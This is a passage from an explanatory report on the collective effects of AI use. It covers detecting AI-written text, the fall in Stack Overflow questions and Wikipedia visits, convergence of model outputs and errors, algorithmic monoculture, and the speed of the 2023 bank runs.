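A complaint, like a claim in the small-claims court example, takes only one approval, so a per-person limit would not have held down the share of AI-assisted text. The same is true for a scientist who submits four papers a year. In these cases the share rose because many people started using the same kind of tool within the same few months, and each could do so without working any faster.

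This holds for complaints and scientific papers, which a person normally has to submit. On the web, though, one operator can use software to publish thousands of pages. About four-fifths of the growth that Visokay and colleagues measured came from the least linked-to sites, which hold 70% of the pages and include hair salons and roofing contractors. Many owners each updating a small site could produce that pattern. But a company that mass-produces pages may also have few links, and the study doesn't count how many people were behind the pages.

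The share of texts written with AI doesn't show whether people are writing more. If an agency received 1,000 complaints last month and 1,000 this month, its workload hasn't changed, however many of them a chatbot drafted. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a study of two million preprints (papers that scientists post before peer review) as evidence that AI has increased the number of submissions. More submissions would add to the total rate of change, while better grammar in the same number of papers would not.

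### Light editing, borrowed words and false alarms

All of these methods detect heavy use better than light use. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) warns that a detector limited to the labels "human" and "AI" will probably miss reviews in which a person made the judgments and a model polished the prose. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared two detectors on reviews of about 600 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. One classified 24% of the reviews as fully AI-generated and 32% as refined by AI, while the other classified 5% and 61%. The first estimate of fully AI-generated reviews was almost five times the second, but the totals for any AI involvement were much closer, at 56% and 66%.

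Pangram Labs' detector, which gave the higher figure, has some independent support. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports a search of authors' comments on ICLR 2026 papers that found 58 accusations of AI-generated reviews. Pangram's detector had flagged 50 of those reviews as fully AI-generated. Authors probably complain about the most blatant cases, though, so this doesn't show much about how well the detector does on subtler ones.

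People can also hide the traces of AI use. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that AI was used in 85% of papers from South Korea in 2025 and 28% from the UK. Part of that difference is surely real, since a model helps most with writing in a foreign language. But Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers may be better at noticing and removing the words that models overuse. Lists of these words also become outdated. In Pew's sample of pages published since ChatGPT's release, a set of AI-typical words including "delve" and "tapestry" was about as common in early 2026 as in early 2024, at 26 uses per 10,000 words. The use of em dashes doubled over the same period, so tracking only the vocabulary would have suggested that AI writing had stopped spreading.

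The excess-word method can also overcount AI-assisted papers, because people pick up the vocabulary themselves. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) looks for this in podcasts and in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. It compares the use of "delve" with a synthetic control, a blend of other words chosen to match its trend before ChatGPT's release. After the release, "delve" rose above the control. Speakers at academic talks may be reading from a script that a model helped to write, but the effect also appeared in podcasts, where people talk more freely. A scientist who now says "delve" unprompted will sooner or later write it, and the method will count her paper as AI-assisted. Holzwarth and colleagues think this effect is smaller and slower than that of direct editing. They concede that their forecast of what people would have written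 without AI gets less reliable every year.

Detectors miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human text, and the net effect on the total depends on how common AI text is. The main detector in Visokay's study wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. At that rate, and with 72% of AI text caught, it would flag about 6% of pages on a web that was 2% AI, and three-quarters of the flagged pages would be false alarms. On a web that was 30% AI, it would flag only about 25%. Raw detector counts therefore tend to overstate AI's share in the early years and understate it in later ones, which makes the spread look slower than it was.

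### Whether a change in wording changes anything else

In the four-factor formula, the effect of one AI-drafted complaint could be close to zero if the customer would have sent the same complaint in worse prose. Measuring the share of AI text can't show whether content changed, so Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the content of new websites changed along with that share over the 33 months to May 2025. In months with more AI text, pages were more similar in meaning and more cheerful. They found no significant sign that factual errors had increased, that writing styles had converged or that pages linked less to outside sources, although most Americans they surveyed believed that accuracy and style had suffered. Neither the positive nor the negative findings are strong, because there are few monthly data points and anything else that rose steadily in those years would show a similar correlation.

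Newspaper articles that the detector flagged as AI-generated were 8.2 times as likely to contain invented claims as those it labelled human. Some of that difference may come from the kind of outlet, since small papers with few editors use AI more and might make more mistakes anyway. Hardly any readers could have allowed for the difference, because in a check of 200 flagged articles, 96.5% did not disclose the use of AI.

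Holzwarth and colleagues compared passages of equal length from different sections of biomedical papers, using data for December 2025. They found signs of AI in 32% of passages from the Methods section, where scientists describe what they did, and in 68% of passages from the Discussion, where they interpret the results. A model that only tidies sentences has little effect in either section, but one that suggests an interpretation could change what other scientists go on to study. Word counts can't distinguish between these two uses.

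None of these methods can measure writing that people have stopped producing. When a programmer asks a chatbot a question instead of posting it on a public forum, neither the question nor the reply someone would have written is there to analyse.

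## What happened to public question sites and Wikipedia

Websites that keep a dated record of every post show what people have stopped writing. Stack Overflow is the largest site where programmers ask one another for help. Members post questions, other members answer them and vote on the answers, and the exchange stays online for others with the same problem. Since 2008 volunteers have built up about 24 million questions and 36 million answers. New questions fell from 207,204 in March 2014, the busiest month, to 1,442 in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), which draws on the site's public database.

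### Comparing one site with similar sites

A site can lose posts because of a holiday, a recession or a change in fashion, so a before-and-after comparison can easily point to the wrong cause. Difference-in-differences removes the effects of causes that affect several sites at once. Researchers choose similar sites that an event should have affected less and measure how those changed over the same period. Suppose posts fall from 1,000 a week to 600 on one site, and from 1,000 to 800 on another that the event barely affected. Without the event, the first site would presumably also have fallen to 800, so the event reduced its posts by 200 out of 800, or 25%. The method assumes that the two sites would otherwise have moved in parallel, which nobody can observe, though researchers can check whether they did so before the event.

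del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, applied this method to the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They compared Stack Overflow with four other sites. Two were for programmers in countries where ChatGPT was officially unavailable, the Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault. The other two, Mathematics Stack Exchange and MathOverflow, were for university-level and research mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT then handled badly.

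The data ran from January 2022 to the end of May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. The model uses the logarithm of weekly posts, so its estimate of −0.163 means that Stack Overflow had *e*^−0.163, or 85%, of the posts it would otherwise have had, an average fall of 15% over the six months. The fall grew as more people started using ChatGPT, and levelled off at about 25% by the end of April 2023.

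The raw count fell further, from about 60,000 posts a week to 40,000 in six months. Before ChatGPT, the weekly count had been dropping by about 7,000 a year, so this was nearly three years' worth of decline. The 25% estimate is probably too low, since some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT anyway. But the estimate for questions alone was only 10%, and it was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

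### Which posts disappeared

The loss matters because ChatGPT seems to have replaced good questions as well as bad ones. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found almost no change in the share of posts that other members voted down. Posts by first-time posters fell by only 8%, compared with a little over 20% for people with between 1 and 100 earlier posts and about 15% for experts with more than 100. Posts about the most widely used programming languages, such as Python and JavaScript, fell the most, presumably because ChatGPT's training data contained more examples of them.

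Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, reached a different conclusion about newcomers. They compared the winter of 2022–23 with the one before and found that the people who still posted had increasingly old accounts, which suggests that newer members were leaving first. The two studies used different measures, and neither settles the question.

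Over a longer period, easy questions declined more than advanced ones. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI model to grade 54,600 questions about Python from 2020 to 2025. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Questions also shifted from the topics with the most existing material to rarer ones. Han and colleagues found no such shift in topics when they ran the same analysis on 2019 to 2022.

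If the whole site had the same mix as the Python questions, the number of advanced questions fell by roughly 90%, from about 17,000 in an average month of 2022 to about 1,800 in December 2025. Their share of the total rose because easier questions fell by an even larger percentage.

### Why Reddit held up better

Burtch and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with programming communities on the discussion site Reddit that cover the same topics. They estimate that Stack Overflow lost about a million visitors a day, or 12% of its traffic, and the number of questions fell as well. They detected no fall in posts on Reddit.

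Burtch and colleagues attribute the difference between the sites to what they call social fabric. People go to Stack Overflow for answers, while programmers use Reddit to talk to each other as well, and a chatbot replaces answers more easily than conversation with other programmers. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the difference between the sites and did not measure anyone's social ties. Their Reddit data also lacked three large communities, including the one for JavaScript.

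Other causes may have helped Reddit since then. A later study found that its communities received more comments after Google began to put AI-written summaries above search results, possibly because the summaries often link to Reddit. AI may also have made posting easier, as on Stack Overflow. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) found that people there who had mostly asked questions began to post more answers, which increasingly resembled ChatGPT's.

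### Stack Overflow up to 2026, and the rival explanations

Both of the 2024 studies are now history, since their data end in the spring of 2023. The later decline was much larger.

| Period | New questions | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 | 182,000 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | 155,000 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | 111,000 |
| 2023 | 788,512 | 66,000 |
| 2024 | 398,648 | 33,000 |
| 2025 | 108,981 | 9,100 |
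| January–July 2026 | 12,322 | 1,800 |

The counts exclude deleted questions. Older questions have had more time to be deleted, so PPC Land thinks the true fall is, if anything, steeper.

Nobody can repeat the difference-in-differences analysis for these later years, so the rival explanations need other tests. Good language models are now available in Russia and China and can do mathematics, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues therefore no longer consider their four sites a fair comparison.

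Stack Overflow's decline began before ChatGPT. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates it to about 2014, and yearly questions fell by 28% between 2020 and 2022, or about 15% a year. At that rate, the site would still have received about 820,000 questions in 2025, more than seven times the actual number. The gap is probably even wider, because the pandemic pushed questions up in 2020 and made the decline over the next two years look steeper than the underlying trend.

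Many programmers also blame Stack Overflow's strict moderation. In one sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% were closed, ignored or voted down without explanation. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* describes programmers moving to Discord and Telegram chat groups from about 2020, because asking questions there was more relaxed. These complaints explain why people were ready to leave, but they were years old when the decline sped up. Strict moderation probably made the decline worse, since beginners who expect a rebuke have more reason to try a chatbot.

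Stack Overflow's ban on posts written by ChatGPT is harder to rule out as a cause of the decline in questions. The ban came within a week of ChatGPT's release, so weekly counts can hardly separate the effects of the two. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) cites a study in which both questions and answers fell after such a ban. But a ban on posting AI-written text gives people little reason to stop asking their own questions, and it can't easily account for a fall of nearly 99% over the next four years.

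Google's summaries came too late to have started the fall in posts. They became standard for American users in May 2024, after weekly posts had already halved in two years. Errors in counting visits affect claims about readers but not the number of posts. Stack Overflow once objected that a widely shared chart of its collapsing traffic reflected changes to its privacy settings, which had made its software record fewer visitors.

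### Wikipedia's readers

Wikipedia has lost a much smaller share of its audience. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts it, reported that views by people had fallen by about 8% compared with the same months of 2024. In a statement that FlowingData reproduces, Marshall Miller, a senior director at the foundation, blamed generative AI, social media, and especially search engines that answer questions on their own pages. By April 2026 the foundation was calling the fall "a structural shift" (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026).

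The 8% figure depends on how well the Foundation can tell people from software. In May 2025 it noticed a surge of traffic, mostly from Brazil, that seemed to be human but came from programs built to evade detection. According to Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise*, it then improved its filters and recounted March to August 2025. If similar programs had already inflated the 2024 figures and nobody recounted those, the true fall is smaller than 8%. If the new filters still miss some disguised programs, that would make the true fall larger.

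The best evidence on search engines comes from *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026). Google's summaries became standard in the United States in May 2024 but did not reach Germany and France until 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the same articles in German and French can serve as a comparison. Across 499,927 articles, average monthly visits from search engines to the English version fell 15.7% after the change, from 4,222 to 3,559. Visits to the German version fell 10.8% over the same period, from 624 to 557. Dividing the share of English visits that remained by the share of German visits that remained gives 0.843/0.892, or about 0.945, so the estimated effect of the summaries is a loss of about 5.5%. With French as the comparison, the estimated loss is 4.8%.

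That is about 100 million visits a month, but only about a third of the raw fall. The size also depends on the comparison. The estimated loss was 16.5% against Japanese articles over a shorter period. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treat that result as support for the direction of the effect, not its size.

Other figures suggest a long decline with several causes. *Wikipedia's traffic drop* (Villa, 2026) sampled 5,000 articles on important subjects in eight languages and found 26% fewer views in the year to March 2026 than in 2016–2019. Mathematics, physical science and technology lost 43% to 85% of their views, while biography and geography lost less than 10% in half the languages. The loss in mathematics fits an AI explanation because chatbots explain mathematics well, but English lost the least even though people use chatbots most heavily in English. Villa thinks AI is probably the biggest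 cause but also lists social media, apps and changes at Google. The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, doubts that AI summaries are the main reason for a 23% fall in visits between 2022 and 2025.

Automated traffic to Wikipedia, meanwhile, is growing. Pew Research Center counted over 88 billion views by crawlers and other programs in 2025. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* attributes 35% of page views to them, but 65% of the most expensive traffic. People mostly read popular pages, which Wikipedia can serve cheaply from stored copies, whereas crawlers also request obscure pages that its main data centre has to supply. The Foundation therefore pays more to serve programs that will never donate or edit.

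### Wikipedia's editors

404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports that the Foundation also fears fewer readers will mean fewer volunteers. So far there is little sign of a sudden loss like Stack Overflow's. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) studied English Wikipedia from 2001 to July 2025. Editing peaked around 2007, and the study reports that edits to articles fell by 55% and the number of people making them fell by 69%, mostly long before ChatGPT. After ChatGPT's release, edits to the pages where volunteers set policy immediately dropped by 22% relative to articles, but there was no lasting change in the trend.

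Reeves and colleagues used article editing as their comparison, so they can't tell whether ChatGPT reduced article editing itself. If it had cut every kind of editing by 30%, their method would have shown no effect. Lyu and colleagues had earlier studied articles and found that recent, popular ones that resembled ChatGPT's answers lost more readers than others, but the evidence that they also lost editors was weaker.

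Chatbots reduced the supply of new material on Stack Overflow much sooner than on Wikipedia. This may be because Stack Overflow readers who couldn't find an answer added to the site by posting a question, whereas most Wikipedia readers never edit.

### One question per person

In 2022 Stack Overflow received about 3,700 new questions a day. If 3,700 people a day each asked a chatbot one question instead, the site would receive none. As with the consumer complaints, a per-person limit would have made no difference. The four-factor formula does not obviously account for this effect, because it counts what AI does after someone approves it, while the site's loss came from people no longer posting questions.

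Each person who turned to a chatbot made a reasonable choice. A programmer got an answer in seconds, read it at her own pace and decided whether to use it. But because she didn't post her question publicly, strangers could not find it later. Fewer questions may also have discouraged people from answering. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced members cut back more on answers than on questions, and they suggest that a smaller audience gave people less reason to contribute, which would mean that each departure made further departures more likely.

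Nobody chose this outcome, and some people had strong reasons to prevent it. The investment company Prosus had paid $1.8 billion for Stack Overflow in June 2021, but the site's owners could only make rules about what people posted there, not about questions people asked elsewhere. Wikipedia's case is a little different because part of its loss followed from one company's decision to put summaries above search results.

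It is debatable whether the loss is serious. The old answers are still online, and many of the missing questions would have repeated them. Knowledge about new tools is more likely to suffer, because the first person to solve a problem with a chatbot's help no longer posts the solution where others can find it. Similarly, *Coding Alone?* (2026) found a weakened link between how much developers produced on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and how much they took part in public reviews and comments.

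Chatbots have also taken over the work of explaining. Ten programmers with the same problem used to read the same page, where they could see competing answers, votes and any comment warning that the top answer was out of date. Now each may get a private answer that the other nine can't see.

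## Whether people who use the same models get the same output

Ten programmers who each ask a chatbot in private can't easily find out whether it gave them all the same answer. If it did, and the answer was wrong, their ten programs contain the same fault. The four-factor formula leaves out how similar the answers are, which affects how much the total can vary. Limiting each person's pace hardly changes that similarity.

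### How a small correlation produces large swings

Statisticians measure how much an uncertain quantity varies by its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The square root of the variance, the standard deviation, is the size of a typical swing. Suppose *N* people each make a decision, each decision has variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. If they decide independently, ρ is zero and the variances add up to *N*σ². Otherwise each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs contributes a further ρσ²:

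variance of the total = *N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ² = *N*σ²[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

If a million commuters each choose between car and train every morning, with even odds and independently of one another, about 500,000 drive, and that number typically varies by only 500. If ρ is 0.01, the term in square brackets is about 10,000 and its square root is 100, so the typical variation is 100 times as large, or 50,000 cars. That is 10% of the average, the same percentage as for a group of 100 independent commuters, of whom 50 drive on an average day, give or take 5.

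Two people whose choices have a correlation of 0.01 would make the same choice on 50.5% of mornings instead of 50%, which nobody would notice by watching them. A travel assistant that everyone uses could cause this correlation by nudging people slightly, so that 55% drive on half the days and 45% drive on the other half.

If a rule allowed only half as many decisions, the typical swing would fall to 25,000 cars and the average to 250,000, so the total would still vary by 10%. Limiting each person's pace doesn't change ρ unless people use the extra time to think for themselves.

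Similar outputs don't always mean correlated decisions. If an AI assistant told 80% of commuters to drive every day, their choices would be alike, but the number of cars would hardly change from one day to the next. Correlation appears when the shared source changes, through a new version, a fault or a piece of news. Financial regulators worry about such changes in markets where many firms rely on the same models. Most experiments on AI measure how alike people's outputs are, which shows how many people a change in the model could move together but is only indirect evidence about ρ.

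### Better stories that resemble one another

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, another could ask the language model GPT-4 for one story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had help. Access to five ideas raised the ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness, which included how publishable a story seemed, by 9.0%. The writers who had scored lowest on a test of creativity gained the most.

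The stories written with AI ideas were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser turned each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and calculated its cosine similarity to the average of the other stories in its group. They multiplied the result by 100, so unrelated texts score near 0 and identical ones score 100. Stories written with one AI idea scored 0.87 points higher than unaided stories, and those written with five ideas scored 0.72 points higher. Both increases are small, about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among the unaided stories. Doshi and Hauser call the result a social dilemma, because each writer gains from the help while readers as a group get a narrower choice.

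The loss of variety has been larger in other tasks. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and work, describes a reanalysis by Meincke and colleagues of an experiment in which people invented toys. Of the ideas produced with ChatGPT, 6% were unique, compared with 100% of those people thought of unaided.

How much variety is lost depends on which part of the work the AI does. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, had 644 people, about half of them native English speakers, write metaphors about experiences such as a boring class or a messy room. Some wrote alone, some chose from metaphors that GPT-4o suggested, and some thought of their own metaphor and let GPT-4o suggest how to explain it. The table gives each metaphor's average similarity to the others on the same topic, so a lower number means more variety.

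| Help from AI | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggested the metaphor | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI explained the writer's own metaphor | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Variety fell clearly only when the AI supplied the ideas. Non-native speakers produced the more varied metaphors on their own, but this advantage was no longer detectable with AI suggestions. When Dong and Yakura also compared the explanations, the texts in which AI had only explained the metaphor were more alike too, because the writers kept their own ideas but expressed them more uniformly.

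People have a reason to let AI supply the metaphor, although that kind of help narrows variety most. When it did, ratings for aptness and clarity rose for both native and non-native speakers. When the AI only gave explanations, the non-native speakers' ratings did not measurably improve. The study is a preprint and covers one short task.

### Suggestions from another culture

In an experiment for *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to draft an email asking their boss for leave. About half of them saw GPT-4o's suggestions for their next few words in grey and could accept each one by pressing Tab.

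The most common suggestions for the food and festival tasks included pizza, sushi and Christmas. The Indian writers accepted 25% of the suggestions they saw in a typical task, compared with 19% for the Americans, and the AI wrote about half of their final text. The suggestions cut their average task from 278 seconds to 180, but made their essays more like the Americans', both in what they mentioned and in how they described it. Some Indian writers presented their own food and festivals as an outsider might.

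The writers reviewed each of these suggestions and rejected most of them. They still moved in the same direction because the suggestions they accepted came from the same source. A limit on key presses would have reduced this shift only by reducing AI use.

The sample was small, and many of the Indian participants had a degree and were used to working on a Western website. People with less contact with American culture might resist the suggestions more or rely on them more.

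### Different models, similar answers

Choosing among AI companies would protect variety if their models answered differently. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind*, using questions with no single right answer from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They sent 100 of these questions to more than 70 models, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 answers was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers was between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly wrote that time is a river, and a smaller group of answers compared it to a weaver.

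Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers look high mainly because they are compared with the similarity between answers to unrelated questions, which is about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same question, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs in one of Jiang's tests. Some convergence remains, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

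The original study also collected no human answers. People have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, so the models may be repeating a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but they suspected that most of the people they paid had used AI.

Still, when they collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% compared time to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so this result overstates how similar the answers were in general.

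Mistakes offer a cleaner test, because a shared wrong answer can't be explained by both models knowing the truth. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models and 14,042 questions, each question had three wrong options, so two models that both got a question wrong would pick the same wrong option a third of the time if they chose among them at random. They did so 60% of the time. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

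Models from the same company agreed more often, but in the first set the difference was only about two percentage points. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern continues, models will become more alike as they improve. Some of the agreement may come from the test questions, since people and models may both be more likely to choose one wrong option than the others. Where the answer key is wrong, good models will also agree on a correct answer that is marked as a mistake.

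Shared mistakes also weaken the automated checks that have taken over much of code review. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss one fault in ten. They will both miss 1 fault in 100 if their misses are independent, but 5.5 in 100 if the correlation between their misses is 0.5. Kim and colleagues similarly found that when one model marked the answers of others, it scored less accurate models too highly because it accepted wrong answers it would have given itself.

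### How a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where planting one crop everywhere lets a single disease destroy the whole harvest. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without a rare shock of this kind, which is the usual fear.

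In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same applicants. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own recruiter or an algorithm. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked applicant who is still available. The algorithm is more accurate than a recruiter, but the recruiters make independent mistakes, while two firms that both use the algorithm get the same ranking.

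A simplified example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose one of a hundred applicants is outstanding and the rest are equally good. A recruiter puts the outstanding applicant first 60% of the time. The algorithm puts her first 70% of the time and second 10%. With so many applicants, two independent lists will rarely have the same wrong person at the top, so the example ignores that case.

If both firms use recruiters, the firm that hires first gets her 60% of the time. The other firm gets her in 60% of the remaining 40% of cases, or 24% of the time. Since each firm is equally likely to go first, each has a 42% chance of hiring her. If both use the algorithm, the first firm gets her 70% of the time and the second only 10%, so each firm's chance is 40%. The table gives one firm's chance of hiring her in each case.

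| | Rival uses a recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a recruiter | 42% | 39% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 49% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each firm's chance of hiring the applicant then falls from 42% to 40%, and the applicant's chance of being hired by either falls from 84% to 80%. This happens because the second firm no longer takes a fresh look at the people the first one missed. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox in road traffic.

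The harm arises only when the algorithm is slightly better than a recruiter. In this example, it has to be right about the top applicant roughly 69% to 74% of the time. At lower accuracy, the algorithm isn't always worth adopting, and at higher accuracy, both firms gain from sharing it. Each firm makes only one hire, so limiting how many hires a recruiter may approve wouldn't help.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the paradox can occur if two conditions hold. First, when two independent lists disagree about who is best, the top person on a list must be better on average than the second. Second, a firm must do better when its rival is less accurate. Some standard ways of modelling mistakes meet both conditions, but under others sharing the algorithm makes no difference or even helps. The losses they calculate are often small. In one example with three firms, each firm's average result falls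 from 0.552 to 0.551, and in another with two firms the loss is about 4%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper bound on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to seriously threaten overall welfare there.

An average can hide what happens to individuals. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who use language models to screen real CVs, with each employer interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. If all of them used the same model for the same job, the same 75% would be rejected everywhere.

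But good recruiters would also agree that some applicants don't suit the job, so random choice isn't a realistic standard. Kim and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that monoculture can help applicants on average. If every employer wants the same people, those people can choose the job they like best, while the number of jobs stays the same.

### Prompts, personal context and a choice of models

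People word their requests differently, which makes the output more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative prompts on their 15 models, such as one that told the model to be a poet known for startling images. Under the most effective prompts, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea for a topic fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise by a statistically significant amount, and more answers became hard to classify. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that AI produced excellent but less varied product ideas, whichever model or prompting strategy the researchers used.

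Context from the user's own material also helps. In tests for the study of Indian and American writers, GPT-4o adapted its suggestions when the text so far had an Indian setting, but otherwise defaulted to Western ones. Personal details alone helped less. Dong and Yakura asked three models to simulate each of their writers, using the person's age, education, first language and other details. Every set of simulated metaphors was less varied than every human set, including the one people wrote with AI suggestions. The best model's metaphors were only 75% as varied as those of people working alone.

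Using more models can reduce correlation if they vary independently. Suppose the million commuters split evenly among four unrelated travel assistants. Commuters who use the same assistant still have a correlation of 0.01, but those who use different ones have none, so the average over all pairs falls to about 0.0025. The total then swings 50 times as widely as with independent commuters, instead of 100 times. Reducing that to 10 times would take 100 unrelated assistants. Kim and colleagues found that models share mistakes, which suggests that real models are far from unrelated, so the benefit would be smaller.

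Using two models at once may also preserve variety. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) analysed short essays by 247 people. Some had no AI help, some used either ChatGPT or Claude, and some used both, with each model giving a different kind of advice. The similarity of the ideas was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one model and 0.737 with two. Essay quality rose by a similar amount in both AI groups.

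That is encouraging, but the difference between one model and two fell just short of statistical significance. The experiment also can't separate the effect of a second model from that of giving the models different roles. People who had two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused, which might put them off using both.

### Laboratory tasks and everyday use

In all of these writing experiments, the researchers chose the task. Jiang and colleagues took their questions from real conversations, but sent each one to the models 50 times with identical wording. In ordinary use, people who ask for help with a letter are in different situations and have different letters to write, so the results vary more than answers to a single set question.

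*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that researchers also often compare text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people. It describes a study of 2,200 college admissions essays in which each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. The result is little evidence of what happens when an applicant writes her own draft and asks a chatbot to improve it. The experiment with explained metaphors suggests that she would keep her ideas but lose some of her style.

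Evidence from larger collections of text is mixed. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, summarises an analysis by Sourati and colleagues of 880,000 texts. They found that language models left the main content unchanged but made the writing simpler and more uniform. Dolezal and colleagues found almost the reverse on new websites, which converged in meaning but not measurably in style. Some websites may use AI to generate whole pages rather than to polish them, which would explain part of the disagreement.

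None of this work measures how strongly people's decisions move together when a shared model changes. Researchers could come much closer with a large provider's records, for example by comparing the advice ChatGPT's free users received, and what they did with it, before and after their default model changed in August 2026.

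## Bank runs and trading surges made of individual decisions

Banks record when each customer withdraws money, so researchers can tell how many people acted together in a bank run and how quickly. Nobody has yet measured this for the users of a shared AI model. The best-documented runs and trading surges happened before AI agents handled customers' money. People made those decisions themselves, and their combined withdrawals or trades still grew faster than anyone could correct.

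### Silicon Valley Bank, 8 to 10 March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served young technology and life-science companies, many of them funded by venture capital. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, those bonds lost value because new ones paid more. By the end of the year, the unrealised losses equalled 104% of the bank's core capital, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC, 2024). The FDIC insures American bank deposits up to $250,000 per depositor, and about 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*.

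On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise $2.25 billion from investors. The same day Silvergate, a bank for cryptocurrency firms, announced that it was closing. On 9 March SVB's customers withdrew more than $40 billion, according to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, published that April. By the next morning the bank expected customers to withdraw over $100 billion more that day. Together the two sums were about 85% of its deposits. California's banking regulator closed SVB that morning, before customers could withdraw most of the second sum.

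### How few decisions it took

The largest 0.5% of SVB's depositors each had at least $49 million there and together held 39% of all deposits, Banking Dive reported. About 800 withdrawals of $49 million would have added up to the $40 billion that left that day. The group's average balance was higher than $49 million, so fewer of its members could have withdrawn the same total. The ten largest accounts held $13.3 billion, according to S&P Global, equal to a third of that day's outflow.

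The real number of withdrawals was probably larger, since smaller customers left too. An actual count exists for Signature Bank in New York, which also failed that weekend. Customers withdrew 20% of its deposits within hours, in only 1,600 withdrawals averaging $11.6 million, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023).

If every dollar withdrawn from SVB had come from an account of exactly $250,000, the outflow would have taken 160,000 withdrawals. As with the consumer complaints, each person would have needed to make only one decision, and everyone could have thought about it for an hour and still withdrawn the money by evening.

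### Faster than 1984 and 2008

The St. Louis Fed compares the 2023 runs with the worst earlier ones since the Great Depression. Dividing each bank's deposit losses by the number of business days gives a rough speed for each run.

| Bank | Run began | Share of deposits insured | Share lost | Business days | Average loss per business day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | May 1984 | 15% | 30% | 7 | 4.3% |
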